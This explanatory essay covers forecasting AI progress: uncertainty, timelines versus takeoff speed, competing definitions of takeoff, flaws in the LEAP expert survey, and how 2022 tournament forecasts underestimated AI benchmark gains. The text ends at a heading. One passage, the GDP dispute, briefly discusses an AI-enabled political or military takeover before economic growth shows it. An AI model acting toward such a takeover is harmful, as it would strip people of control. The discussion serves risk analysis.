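# Forecasting the speed of technological progress under radical uncertainty, and why forecasts of slow progress often fail

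## What makes the speed of progress hard to forecast

Technological forecasting is the attempt to estimate when a technology will reach a stated level of performance and how quickly things will change afterward. Governments use these estimates to plan power grids and write regulation, and companies use them to decide what to build. The most active area today is forecasting artificial intelligence (AI), especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. AI forecasts are unusually plentiful, and many include dates, some of which have passed, so we can check those forecasts. A common criticism is that forecasts of slow progress tend to be wrong.

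### Risk, uncertainty and inventions nobody can describe

The economist Frank Knight classified probability judgments by their basis in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). We can calculate that a perfect die gives a six one time in six, and Knight thought it would be ridiculous to throw one a few hundred thousand times to find out. Nobody can calculate the chance of a house fire that way, but an insurer can estimate it by counting fires among many similar houses. Similarly, a buyer cannot know whether a particular used car will break down within a year, but a garage can estimate the chance from records of a few thousand cars of that model and age, then adjust it slightly after a look under the bonnet.

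Other judgments have no group of similar cases to draw on. Knight's example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer makes an estimate and has some sense of how far to trust it, but the situation is so nearly unique that nobody can tabulate others like it. Knight proposed using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and keeping "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A champagne maker can count burst bottles as a regular cost because a steady share of them burst, but a decision that comes up only once has no such average.

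John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), and placed new technology in the more uncertain category. He considered roulette not uncertain at all, life expectancy slightly uncertain, and the weather "only moderately" so. The prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, and the obsolescence of a new invention were uncertain in a stronger sense. "We simply do not know," he wrote of these. He added that people have to act anyway, and so behave as if they had done the calculation.

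In *Radical Uncertainty*, the economists Kay and King (2020) call uncertainty resolvable if someone can remove it by looking something up or can represent it with a known probability distribution. The rest is radical uncertainty, where "we often do not even know the kinds of things that might happen". Anyone trying to forecast the smartphone in 1976 faced radical uncertainty. Kay remarked in a 2016 newspaper column, also titled *Radical uncertainty*, that the economist Milton Friedman would not have understood a description of a smartphone in 1976, let alone have put a sensible probability on its invention. More data would not have helped much, because forecasters must be able to say what an invention is before they can ask when it will arrive. In what follows, radical uncertainty means that nobody can determine the possible outcomes, or their probabilities, from data or agreed theory.

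The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no society can predict its own history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains his reasoning that the growth of knowledge shapes history, and no society can scientifically predict what it will know in the future. If the argument works, it should apply most strongly to technology, since technology is applied knowledge. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's conclusion follows trivially from his definition of future knowledge as knowledge people do not have now. The essay also mentions a simpler reply, that some people at the start of the twentieth century foresaw television without any idea of how to build a set.

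That simpler reply matters more for forecasting dates. Someone who tries to forecast AGI today is closer to the people who foresaw television than to Friedman in 1976. The forecaster can easily describe a machine that could do any job now done from a home computer, but lacks a reliable measure of how much work remains and has even less idea of what people will do with the machine afterwards. So forecasting the date of AGI seems to fall somewhere between the case of the used car and that of the smartphone nobody had imagined. Knight allowed for such intermediate cases, since he held that nothing in experience is absolutely unique and that cases range by degrees from one extreme to the other.

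### The date and the speed

A timeline is a forecast of when technology will reach a stated level. Takeoff is AI's progress from a stated lower level of ability to a stated higher one, and its speed is measured by how long that takes. Someone can expect AGI soon without expecting a very fast takeoff, though people often assume the first implies the second.

When AI will match the best human researchers and how quickly it will then far surpass them are separate questions. Suppose Ana expects AI to match them in 2029 but to take another fifteen years to far surpass them, because every improvement will need long experiments and new chip factories. Ben expects no match before 2050. But he thinks only a single idea is missing, and that by 2050 the world will have enough computers to exploit it at once, so AI will go from matching the best researchers to far surpassing them in six months. Ben would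 usually be considered the more cautious forecaster, yet under his forecast society has six months to adjust during this takeoff, compared with fifteen years under Ana's.

In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that reaching AGI soon does not imply a sudden jump to systems far beyond human ability. They also distinguish takeoff from diffusion, the speed at which existing abilities change the wider economy. AI abilities could advance quickly inside a few laboratories while shops and hospitals carried on much as before.

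Still, the date of AGI and the speed of takeoff may influence each other. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* considers four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff. Many OpenAI staff thought a short timeline with a slow takeoff was the safest combination, partly because they expected a slow takeoff to be more likely if it started early. If they were right, evidence that changes a forecaster's estimate of the date should also change their estimate of the speed.

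### Slow forecasts and slow scenarios

A slow forecast is a claim that progress will be slow, such as "no AGI before 2045". A slow scenario is a description of what the world would be like if progress were slow, including who governs, which companies lead, what work people do, and what machines can and cannot do. A scenario may or may not have a probability attached.

*AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a scenario of slower progress that the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. Without their intervention, it would have arrived in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, gave a median of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thought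 that economic output might double every year even under the slowdown.

A slow forecast fails if the event comes early, and anyone with a calendar and an agreed definition of the event can catch the error. A scenario that describes life under slow progress can fail even if its date is exactly right. If AGI does not arrive until 2050, a person who predicted "not before 2045" will have been correct. But if the same person also wrote an essay about office life in 2040, with the chatbots, leading firms and employment law of 2026 unchanged, nearly every line of that essay could be wrong.

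This problem should get worse the further ahead one tries to forecast. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares a world in which transformative AI arrives in 2028 with one in which it arrives in 2035. The 2028 world probably has the same American president, the same main companies and roughly the same technology as today. By 2035, a financial bubble may have burst and taken down the current leaders, export controls may have pushed China to build a strong chip industry, and unemployment may have reached double figures. Ord also notes that nine years before he wrote, large language models and the transformer, the network design they are built on, did not exist. Anyone describing the AI of 2026 back then would have had to anticipate inventions that nobody had made yet, as in the smartphone example. Forecasts of slow progress avoid this problem because they don't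 specify what will happen in the intervening years.

### Probabilities over dates

Whether anyone should attach probabilities to such matters is itself in dispute, but forecasters do it constantly, and their numbers have definite meanings. A probability distribution for a date spreads 100% of belief over the possible years, with some of it perhaps on "never". Ord's essay reports one that Kokotajlo gave for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Three figures describe it:

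| Term | Meaning | Kokotajlo's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | The single likeliest date | 2028 |
| Median | The date with half the probability before it | 2030 |
| 80% interval | The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles | 2027 to some time after 2050 |

The mode comes before the median because the event cannot happen in the past but can happen very late, which gives the curve a steep front and a long tail. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the event would happen by the mode of his curve. He put 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. The next term was therefore the most likely, but he still gave a 65% chance that the event would not happen in it.

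Someone who hears Kokotajlo say "2030" will probably think he means roughly 2029 to 2031. Ord suspects that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. Even the wide 80% interval leaves a 20% chance that the date falls outside it.

Almost no single outcome could refute a distribution like that, so many forecasts are needed to test calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred different events a 70% chance, about seventy should happen. Similarly, about eighty out of a hundred 80% intervals should contain the true answer.

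The meteorologist Glenn Brier devised the Brier score, which grades a yes-or-no forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gave a 20% chance that an AI system would pass an examination by December, and the system passed, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Averaged over many questions, the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Forecasters also can't expect to score better by stating a probability other than the one they believe. If the real chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

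This kind of scoring works only on questions with clear answers, and Kay complained that these are often the less interesting ones. For example, "How will the Syrian war develop?" becomes a question about how many refugees will land in Europe in a given year.

### Exponential growth

Forecasts of technology also depend heavily on the shape of growth. A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods. The table compares a quantity that gains one unit a year with one that doubles every year.

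| Years from now | Gains 1 a year | Doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |

After two years, an observer might not be able to tell the columns apart, given ordinary measurement error. After seven, the doubling quantity has covered only an eighth of the distance to its year-ten level, so someone who judges by the remaining gap will think that level is far away when it is three years off.

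When growth is exponential, a forecaster can be badly wrong about how much progress is necessary and still get the date roughly right, provided that the growth rate is right and holds. If a forecaster expects a doubling every twelve months, a goal of about 1,000 times the present level is ten doublings, or ten years, away. If the goal is really 10,000 times the present level, the date slips by a little over three years, because a factor of ten is only about 3.3 doublings. If the goal is right but the doubling time is eighteen months, the date slips by five years, and it would slip further for a more distant goal.

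Sarma and colleagues cite figures showing that the computation used to train leading AI models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, but this trend may not continue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Popper distinguished trends from laws of nature because a trend depends on the conditions that produced it and can stop or reverse when they change.

### What weather forecasters have

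Weather forecasters work under better conditions than people who forecast technology. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain for tomorrow learns the outcome tomorrow, and can make hundreds of such forecasts in a year. The physics of the atmosphere stays the same, so last year's errors are a good guide to this year's. These conditions are close to those Kay (2020) sets for accepting a probability in *Radical Uncertainty*, a policy brief named after his book with King. He requires either a stable process whose mathematics people know or a long record of outcomes, as with motor accidents. Popper was stricter about long-range prophecy. He thought it required a system that is isolated, stationary and recurrent, which is why astronomers can predict eclipses. An industry that is trying to invent replacements for its present methods fits none of these conditions well.

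The arrival of AGI is a single event, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues could point to no forecaster whom it had yet proved right or wrong. Feedback on long forecasts is also slow, since a person who predicts 2045 may have to wait until then to learn from a mistake. Knight saw a partial solution. When an event has no similar cases, one can check how often the same person's judgments were right in other situations, and measuring calibration is a careful way to do this.

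It is unclear how much skill at short-range forecasting helps with forecasting AGI. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who is well calibrated on precise, short-range questions may be poorly calibrated on vague, long-range ones. AI researchers know the field but mostly have no record as forecasters, while superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) mostly do not know the field. Nobody has the data to say how much weight each group's forecasts deserve.

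Forecasts of technology can also affect the progress they predict. A prediction that AGI is near attracts money and talented people, which may make it arrive sooner, and a prediction that it is far off may delay it. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The chip industry adopted it as a planning target, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. Such a target can make progress steadier. It also means that the long success of Moore's law is weaker evidence about trends that no industry has adopted as a target.

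## Defining "fast" and "slow" so that a forecast can be scored

Anyone who calls progress "fast" or "slow" has chosen what to measure, where to start and stop, how to measure time, and who decides the result. Most people make these choices without noticing, so two people can disagree about the speed of progress while expecting the same future, or seem to agree while expecting very different ones.

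### Ability, use and economic output

A forecaster might measure what AI can do, how much people use it, or how much it changes economic output. With robotaxis, ability was far ahead of use. In spring 2025, Waymo's cars could drive paying passengers around Phoenix and San Francisco without human help. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) estimated that driverless cars provided only about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips.

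Economic output may lag even further behind. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Even then, the economists expected the American economy to grow by only about 3.5% a year in 2050, a rate that doubles output in about twenty years. If they are right, a forecast of "rapid progress" could be correct about what AI can do but wrong about economic output.

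Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how quickly AI would improve. Asking these experts about GDP would therefore be a poor way to find out how fast they expect AI to improve.

### Thresholds, clocks and judges

Measuring speed also requires a defined start and end. AI Impacts, a research group, reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. It adds that people are generally vague about what would count as a takeoff having occurred. Suppose AI can do 20% of office tasks in 2027, 50% in 2030, 90% in 2032 and all of them in 2033. A forecaster who measures from 20% until AI can do all the tasks will report a takeoff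 of six years, while one who measures from 90% will report one year.

A threshold should also specify a maximum cost and a minimum reliability. Otherwise a system that wrote one good program in twenty attempts, at a cost of a million dollars, might count as able to write programs.

Most forecasts use calendar time, which suits anyone who wants to know how long a parliament will have to respond. Forecasters can also count in doublings of the economy, since two years is a long time if output doubles every six months. They should also decide whether to measure from when a company builds a system or from when it starts selling it, because months may pass in between.

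Finally, someone has to decide whether the forecast came true. A statistics office can settle a forecast about GDP, but no office determines when AGI has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) counts AGI as having arrived once more than half of a panel of experts agree that it exists. A panel can judge things that no statistic covers, but its membership can change over the years, and its members may raise their standards as they get used to better machines.

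### Three definitions of takeoff speed

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with recent growth of around 3%. The table shows two invented economies whose output doubles in year five.

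| Year | Growth with a slow takeoff | Growth with a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 18% | 4% |
| 3 | 25% | 6% |
| 4 | 30% | 10% |
| Years 1 to 4 together | 111% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. If the two could overlap, any growing economy that doubled in one year would also have doubled over the four years that included it, and every takeoff would count as slow.

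Christiano's definition is exact, but nobody can apply it until world output has doubled in a single year, which may never happen. In the future that Karger's economists described, AI surpasses people at most tasks, but the definition leaves open indefinitely whether progress was fast or slow.

The researcher Tom Davidson instead defines takeoff by ability, as the period from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do 100%. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains why the share of tasks matters. If a coding assistant does 1% of the work of building the next AI, the next AI arrives slightly sooner. As the share rises to 5%, 50% and then 100%, each generation could speed up the next by more.

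Davidson's definition measures takeoff from well before AI matches people, so it includes years in which AI might already be changing a great deal. To score a forecast with it, someone has to list the cognitive tasks and decide how much each counts. A few remaining tasks can also delay the end date by years. If AI can do 99% of tasks in 2030 but can't do the rest until 2040, Davidson's takeoff lasts ten years longer, even though most of the change in ability happened by 2030.

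A third approach uses milestones in AI research. The AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Takeoff speed is then the time from one of these milestones to a later one, such as superintelligence.

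These milestones track the work that could let AI speed up its own progress, and they don't require a list of every task in the economy. But no company is likely to face such a choice, so outsiders would have to guess what it would prefer, using information it has good reasons to keep secret.

A forecaster can also ask directly whether research has sped up. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), which surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. It asked them how likely automated AI research would be to cause a rapid acceleration if AI systems achieved certain results in evaluations. Linking the forecast to evaluation results gives forecasters something they can check before any acceleration occurs.

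### The dispute over GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo has argued against using GDP to define either timelines or takeoff speeds. He cares most about what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Growth comes only after AI has the necessary abilities and companies have built factories, replaced old systems and spread the technology widely. A political or military takeover might take less time, and it might work with AI that is too expensive to affect the economy much. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run could not replace ordinary office workers, but it could advise a political faction. Rival governments might also keep their best systems to themselves, in which case growth would be a poor measure of what AI could do.

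Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers controlled the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, but growth in world output did not take off until well into the industrial revolution. A critic replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, enough to double it in five centuries, and by about 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his case less than he had thought.

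His argument does not depend on that example, because it is easy to imagine GDP growth accelerating suddenly without a sudden rise in danger, or the reverse. In one of his scenarios, AI improves gradually over many years, with many competing developers and plenty of warning, but factories and regulators delay its use. Growth then jumps from 3% a year to 300%, which is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. In another, a government suddenly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI quickly gets past its human opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy at once, so output still doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

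In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, also expected GDP to give little warning. He thought it would probably stay on trend until the world abruptly ended. He pointed out that designing a vaccine in an hour rather than a day achieves little when regulators take up most of the remaining time.

Kokotajlo prefers to define a slow takeoff by whether small failures come before catastrophic ones, whether many different AI systems and projects exist, how worried people are, and how strange the world has already become. He admits that this definition is too imprecise to settle a bet. It seems better to use his list to decide what to prepare for, and to score forecasts on measured abilities, with GDP as a separate question. An advantage of GDP is still that people with no stake in AI forecasting collect it.

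### Why a slow takeoff can mean more change sooner

Christiano thought his disagreement with people who expected a fast takeoff was mostly about the years before superintelligence. If takeoff is slow, he wrote, "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner." Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2040. With a slow takeoff, world output might double between 2034 and 2038, so growth in 2037 would be faster than ever before, whereas with a fast takeoff 2037 might look fairly ordinary.

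Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to come later. Someone who expects it in 2060, with the four-year doubling in the 2050s, expects less change by 2037 than someone who forecasts a sudden takeoff in 2036. Christiano's claim holds if both sides agree on the date of superintelligence but may not otherwise, so a forecaster who says "slow takeoff" should also give a date.

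Christiano's definition also makes it hard to combine a slow takeoff with a very early date for explosive growth. If world output doubles within 2030, the takeoff counts as slow only if output first doubled between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029, which requires average growth of about 19% a year. World growth in 2026 is far below that. So someone who expects output to double within 2030 should mostly expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even if AI takes many years to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing 100%.

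### A flawed question about 2030

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) shows that even professionals find it difficult to write a good question. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 to collect monthly forecasts about AI. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers, and surveyed superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

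In the first survey, the panelists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that writes good literature reviews but rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, and it can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person up to five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and autonomous AI researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months.

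Panelists were instructed to consider what AI could do, whether or not anyone used it. An ability counted only if it cost no more than a suitable professional's pay for the same amount of time, and typically only if the AI was at least as reliable as such a professional. In December 2030 the institute will ask the panel which scenario best matches the progress made by then.

The report originally gave the average expert's probabilities as 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. It described the slow scenario as a plateau with "few improvements in capabilities relative to today".

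In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) strongly disagreed with that description. Bouchard considered the slow scenario close to AGI, or AGI outright, and objected that the survey had no option in which AI stagnated or improved only modestly. Bouchard was concerned about anchoring, people's tendency to adjust their answers toward the numbers or options they see first. A panelist who saw the slow scenario at the bottom of the scale might treat it as the least progress anyone could reasonably expect.

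Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, replied that panelists had to choose the scenario that matched best, so stagnation would count as slow. Murphy argued that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other questions allowed for much less progress. Murphy also said that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. Bouchard answered that the words "best matching" did nothing to prevent anchoring, and that nobody could measure anchoring from a single version of the survey.

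Bouchard is right about that. The low share for the slow scenario might mean that panelists expected plenty of progress, or that the options had influenced them. Giving half the panel a version with a stagnation option would have helped separate these explanations. But Murphy's reply shows that adding the option would not have been enough, since panelists also disagreed about what AI could do on the day they answered.

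### Predicted votes are not probabilities

Another, simpler mistake was to read the panelists' answers as the probability of each scenario. LEAP had asked them what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Bouchard compared this to an election. If a forecaster predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be 80% or 90%, and is certainly not 55%.

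In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal worked out how much difference this could make. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She also thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the panel's most common answer if rapid progress happens, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Her probability that "rapid" will be the most common answer should then be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

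The best prediction of the vote share also depends on the scoring rule. The institute penalizes squared error, so the average of the possible results scores best. With similar assumptions about how the panel would vote, titotal calculated that a panelist should therefore answer about 35%. If the institute penalized absolute error instead, the best answer would be about 20%, the result in the more likely case. So someone who sees a 23% chance of rapid AI progress could correctly answer 36%, 35% or 20%, depending on the wording and the scoring.

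Probably few panelists did this calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. One forecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. Some panelists probably gave their own probability while others predicted votes, so nobody can recover what the average expert believed.

The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The team defended asking about votes on the grounds that it can score those predictions in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario happened. It also argued that the report's five main findings rested on other evidence as well. titotal accepted both points but thought LEAP should have asked for the panelists' own probabilities too.

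Karger and colleagues later did ask for them, using nearly identical scenarios. The average economist gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 61.4%, which leaves 38.6% for the slow one, about ten points more than LEAP's experts gave it. The gap could come from the different wording, people or dates, since nobody assigned the two versions at random.

### The slow scenario at the end of 2026

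The slow scenario describes a world that is still four years away, but parts of it are already out of date.

| Slow scenario for the end of 2030 | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and human-run labs make almost all breakthroughs | Overtaken in mathematics, where AI has solved major open problems |
| AI can do about half of eight-hour freelance software jobs | Reached, and probably overtaken: leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more |
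| AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student, and cleans and analyzes data | Reached |
| AI writes respectable short stories, but its novels need heavy rewriting | Stories reached; readers will disagree about novels |
| AI makes three-minute songs as good as a major label's in a blind comparison | Probably reached, depending on the songs and the listeners |
| AI resolves most complaints to a company | Depends heavily on the company |
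| AI handles short household errands online and books a week's vacation | Probably reached for simple requests |
| No car can drive everywhere that a person can | Still true |
| Home robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Not overtaken |
| Factory robots do precise, repetitive work but adapt poorly | Not overtaken |

The slow scenario's software clause requires success on about half of eight-hour jobs. METR measures a related quantity, a model's time horizon, which is the length of task in human working time that the model completes at a stated success rate. These measurements changed quickly, even at a success rate of 80%, which is higher than the clause requires. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours in April 2026. In May, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's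 Mythos model.

Robots have progressed much less. When Bouchard checked in December 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032, after the scenario's deadline. The scenario's robot is less capable, since it works slowly and needs help, but its dishwasher task is still one of the harder parts of this supposedly slow scenario to achieve.

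In a comment on titotal's article, Bouchard put the chance that AI would have the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well below 0.1%. A year later, AI had most of the abilities that need only a computer. The forecast could still come true if robots fall short of their part of the scenario, but 0.1% now looks far too low. Bouchard's criticism of the question was mostly right, but the forecast was much too pessimistic about software.

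No single scenario matches the AI of 2026. It has gone well beyond the slow scenario in mathematics, but not in driving or robotics. If progress is still this uneven in 2030, panelists who agree on every fact may vote differently because some care more about mathematics and others about robotics. The result would then depend partly on the panel's interests, and a forecaster could lose points without having been wrong about AI.

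### How much wording can change an answer

The best-known example is a 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at major AI conferences, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, while others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation. Bouchard gives the median dates as 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a difference of 69 years.

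An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers may have noticed different obstacles in each case. "Tasks" may bring to mind separate pieces of work, such as translating a page, and "occupations" surgeons and priests and the trust people place in them. Murphy thought it reasonable to dispute that the two were equivalent.

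AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the task and occupation answers. This makes sense if they are two noisy measurements of the same belief. But if the researchers were imagining different events, the combined date does not forecast either one. Both medians are also out of date, since they predate the AI of 2025 and 2026, and Grace's *FAQ* lists a further round of the survey for 2024.

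The format in which people state a probability can change their answer. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked about human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%, or 1 in 20. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Murphy objected that very small probabilities are a special problem. This is plausible, because most people rarely write a percentage with five zeros after the decimal point. The difference is probably much smaller for a question about 2030, but measuring it would require testing the question in both formats.

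### A checklist and a rewritten question

LEAP's 2026 question about AGI is much better. A system counts as AGI if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The Forecasting Research Institute asked two separate questions: how likely it was that a majority of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2050. The year applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, so the two answers together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, not the 50% a reader might infer from the median year alone.

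Before publishing a question about the speed of progress, a forecaster should check the following:

- It measures ability, use or output, and does not mix them.
- The start, the end, the cost limit and the required success rate are all numbers.
- The possible answers include no progress at all and more progress than the author expects.
- People give their own probability. Any prediction about a panel's votes is a separate question.
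- "Will it happen?" is separate from "When, if it happens?"
- Someone named in advance decides the result by a fixed date, with a replacement if they cannot.
- Different people have answered at least two wordings, and the author has compared the results.

The software part of the LEAP scenarios could become the following question. The jobs and the starting score are invented.

> A private collection contains 200 freelance software jobs from 2025, each of which took an experienced engineer about 400 hours. Today's best commercial AI system completes 20 of them without human help, for no more than the engineer's fee. How many will the best system complete under the same conditions on December 31, 2030? Forecasters give a probability for each range: 0 to 30, 31 to 100, 101 to 179, and 180 to 200. Three engineers named in advance will judge the work by majority vote, without knowing whether a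 person or an AI did it.

Stagnation now has its own range, so someone who expects it can say so without also accepting claims about songs or dishwashers. To forecast takeoff speed as well, the same people could estimate the number of months between the first system that completes 100 jobs and the first that completes 180, and give a separate probability that no system ever completes 180.

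## Where forecasts of slow AI progress went wrong

Over the past few years, forecasters have made many numerical predictions about AI with specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to check the predictions. Most of the forecasts about what AI could do underestimated the speed of progress, and some will probably turn out to be decades off. The cause is harder to identify because several explanations fit the same mistakes.

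### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, argued with each other and forecast again, with incentives for accuracy and persuasive arguments. The institute asked 172 questions, and 38 had answers by mid-2025.

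Four of those 38 questions were about how well AI would perform on difficult tests. Three used benchmarks, fixed sets of problems for comparing AI models. MATH contains problems from mathematics contests, MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual results.

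| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the Olympiad had been a yes-or-no question, a superforecaster who said 2.3% would have a Brier score of about 0.95, close to the worst possible. The expert figure of 8.6% would give a score of about 0.84.

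These four mistakes had much the same cause. Improvement in language models raised all the scores, so anyone who failed to expect it was likely to get all four questions wrong.

The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting it to progress faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

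Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. AI experts may have done better because they knew more about AI, or because specialists tend to expect a lot from new technology. The tournament's results fit both explanations. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

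### Simple rules and group medians

The participants did much better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants failed to beat two very simple rules. One predicted no change, and the other, trend extrapolation, continued a measured rate of change.

The institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The rules do well on questions like these, so this result doesn't show that anyone could have forecast AI progress by extending a trend line. On MATH, by contrast, a Google model called Minerva raised the best score from 7% to 50% in one step in the summer of 2022, and extrapolating from the earlier scores would hardly have predicted that.

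Combining forecasts helped more. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecast. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

A median cancels errors in opposite directions. Suppose five people predict scores of 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70 on a test. If the result is 52, the median is wrong by only 2 points, while the individual predictions are wrong by about 16 on average. If the result is 80, every prediction is too low, and the median is wrong by 30 points, compared with an average of 34. So a median does little to correct the error when most people are wrong in the same direction, as they were about AI.

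The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. A better test for AGI will come in 2030, when the institute resolves a question on whether Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasters who had already been wrong once

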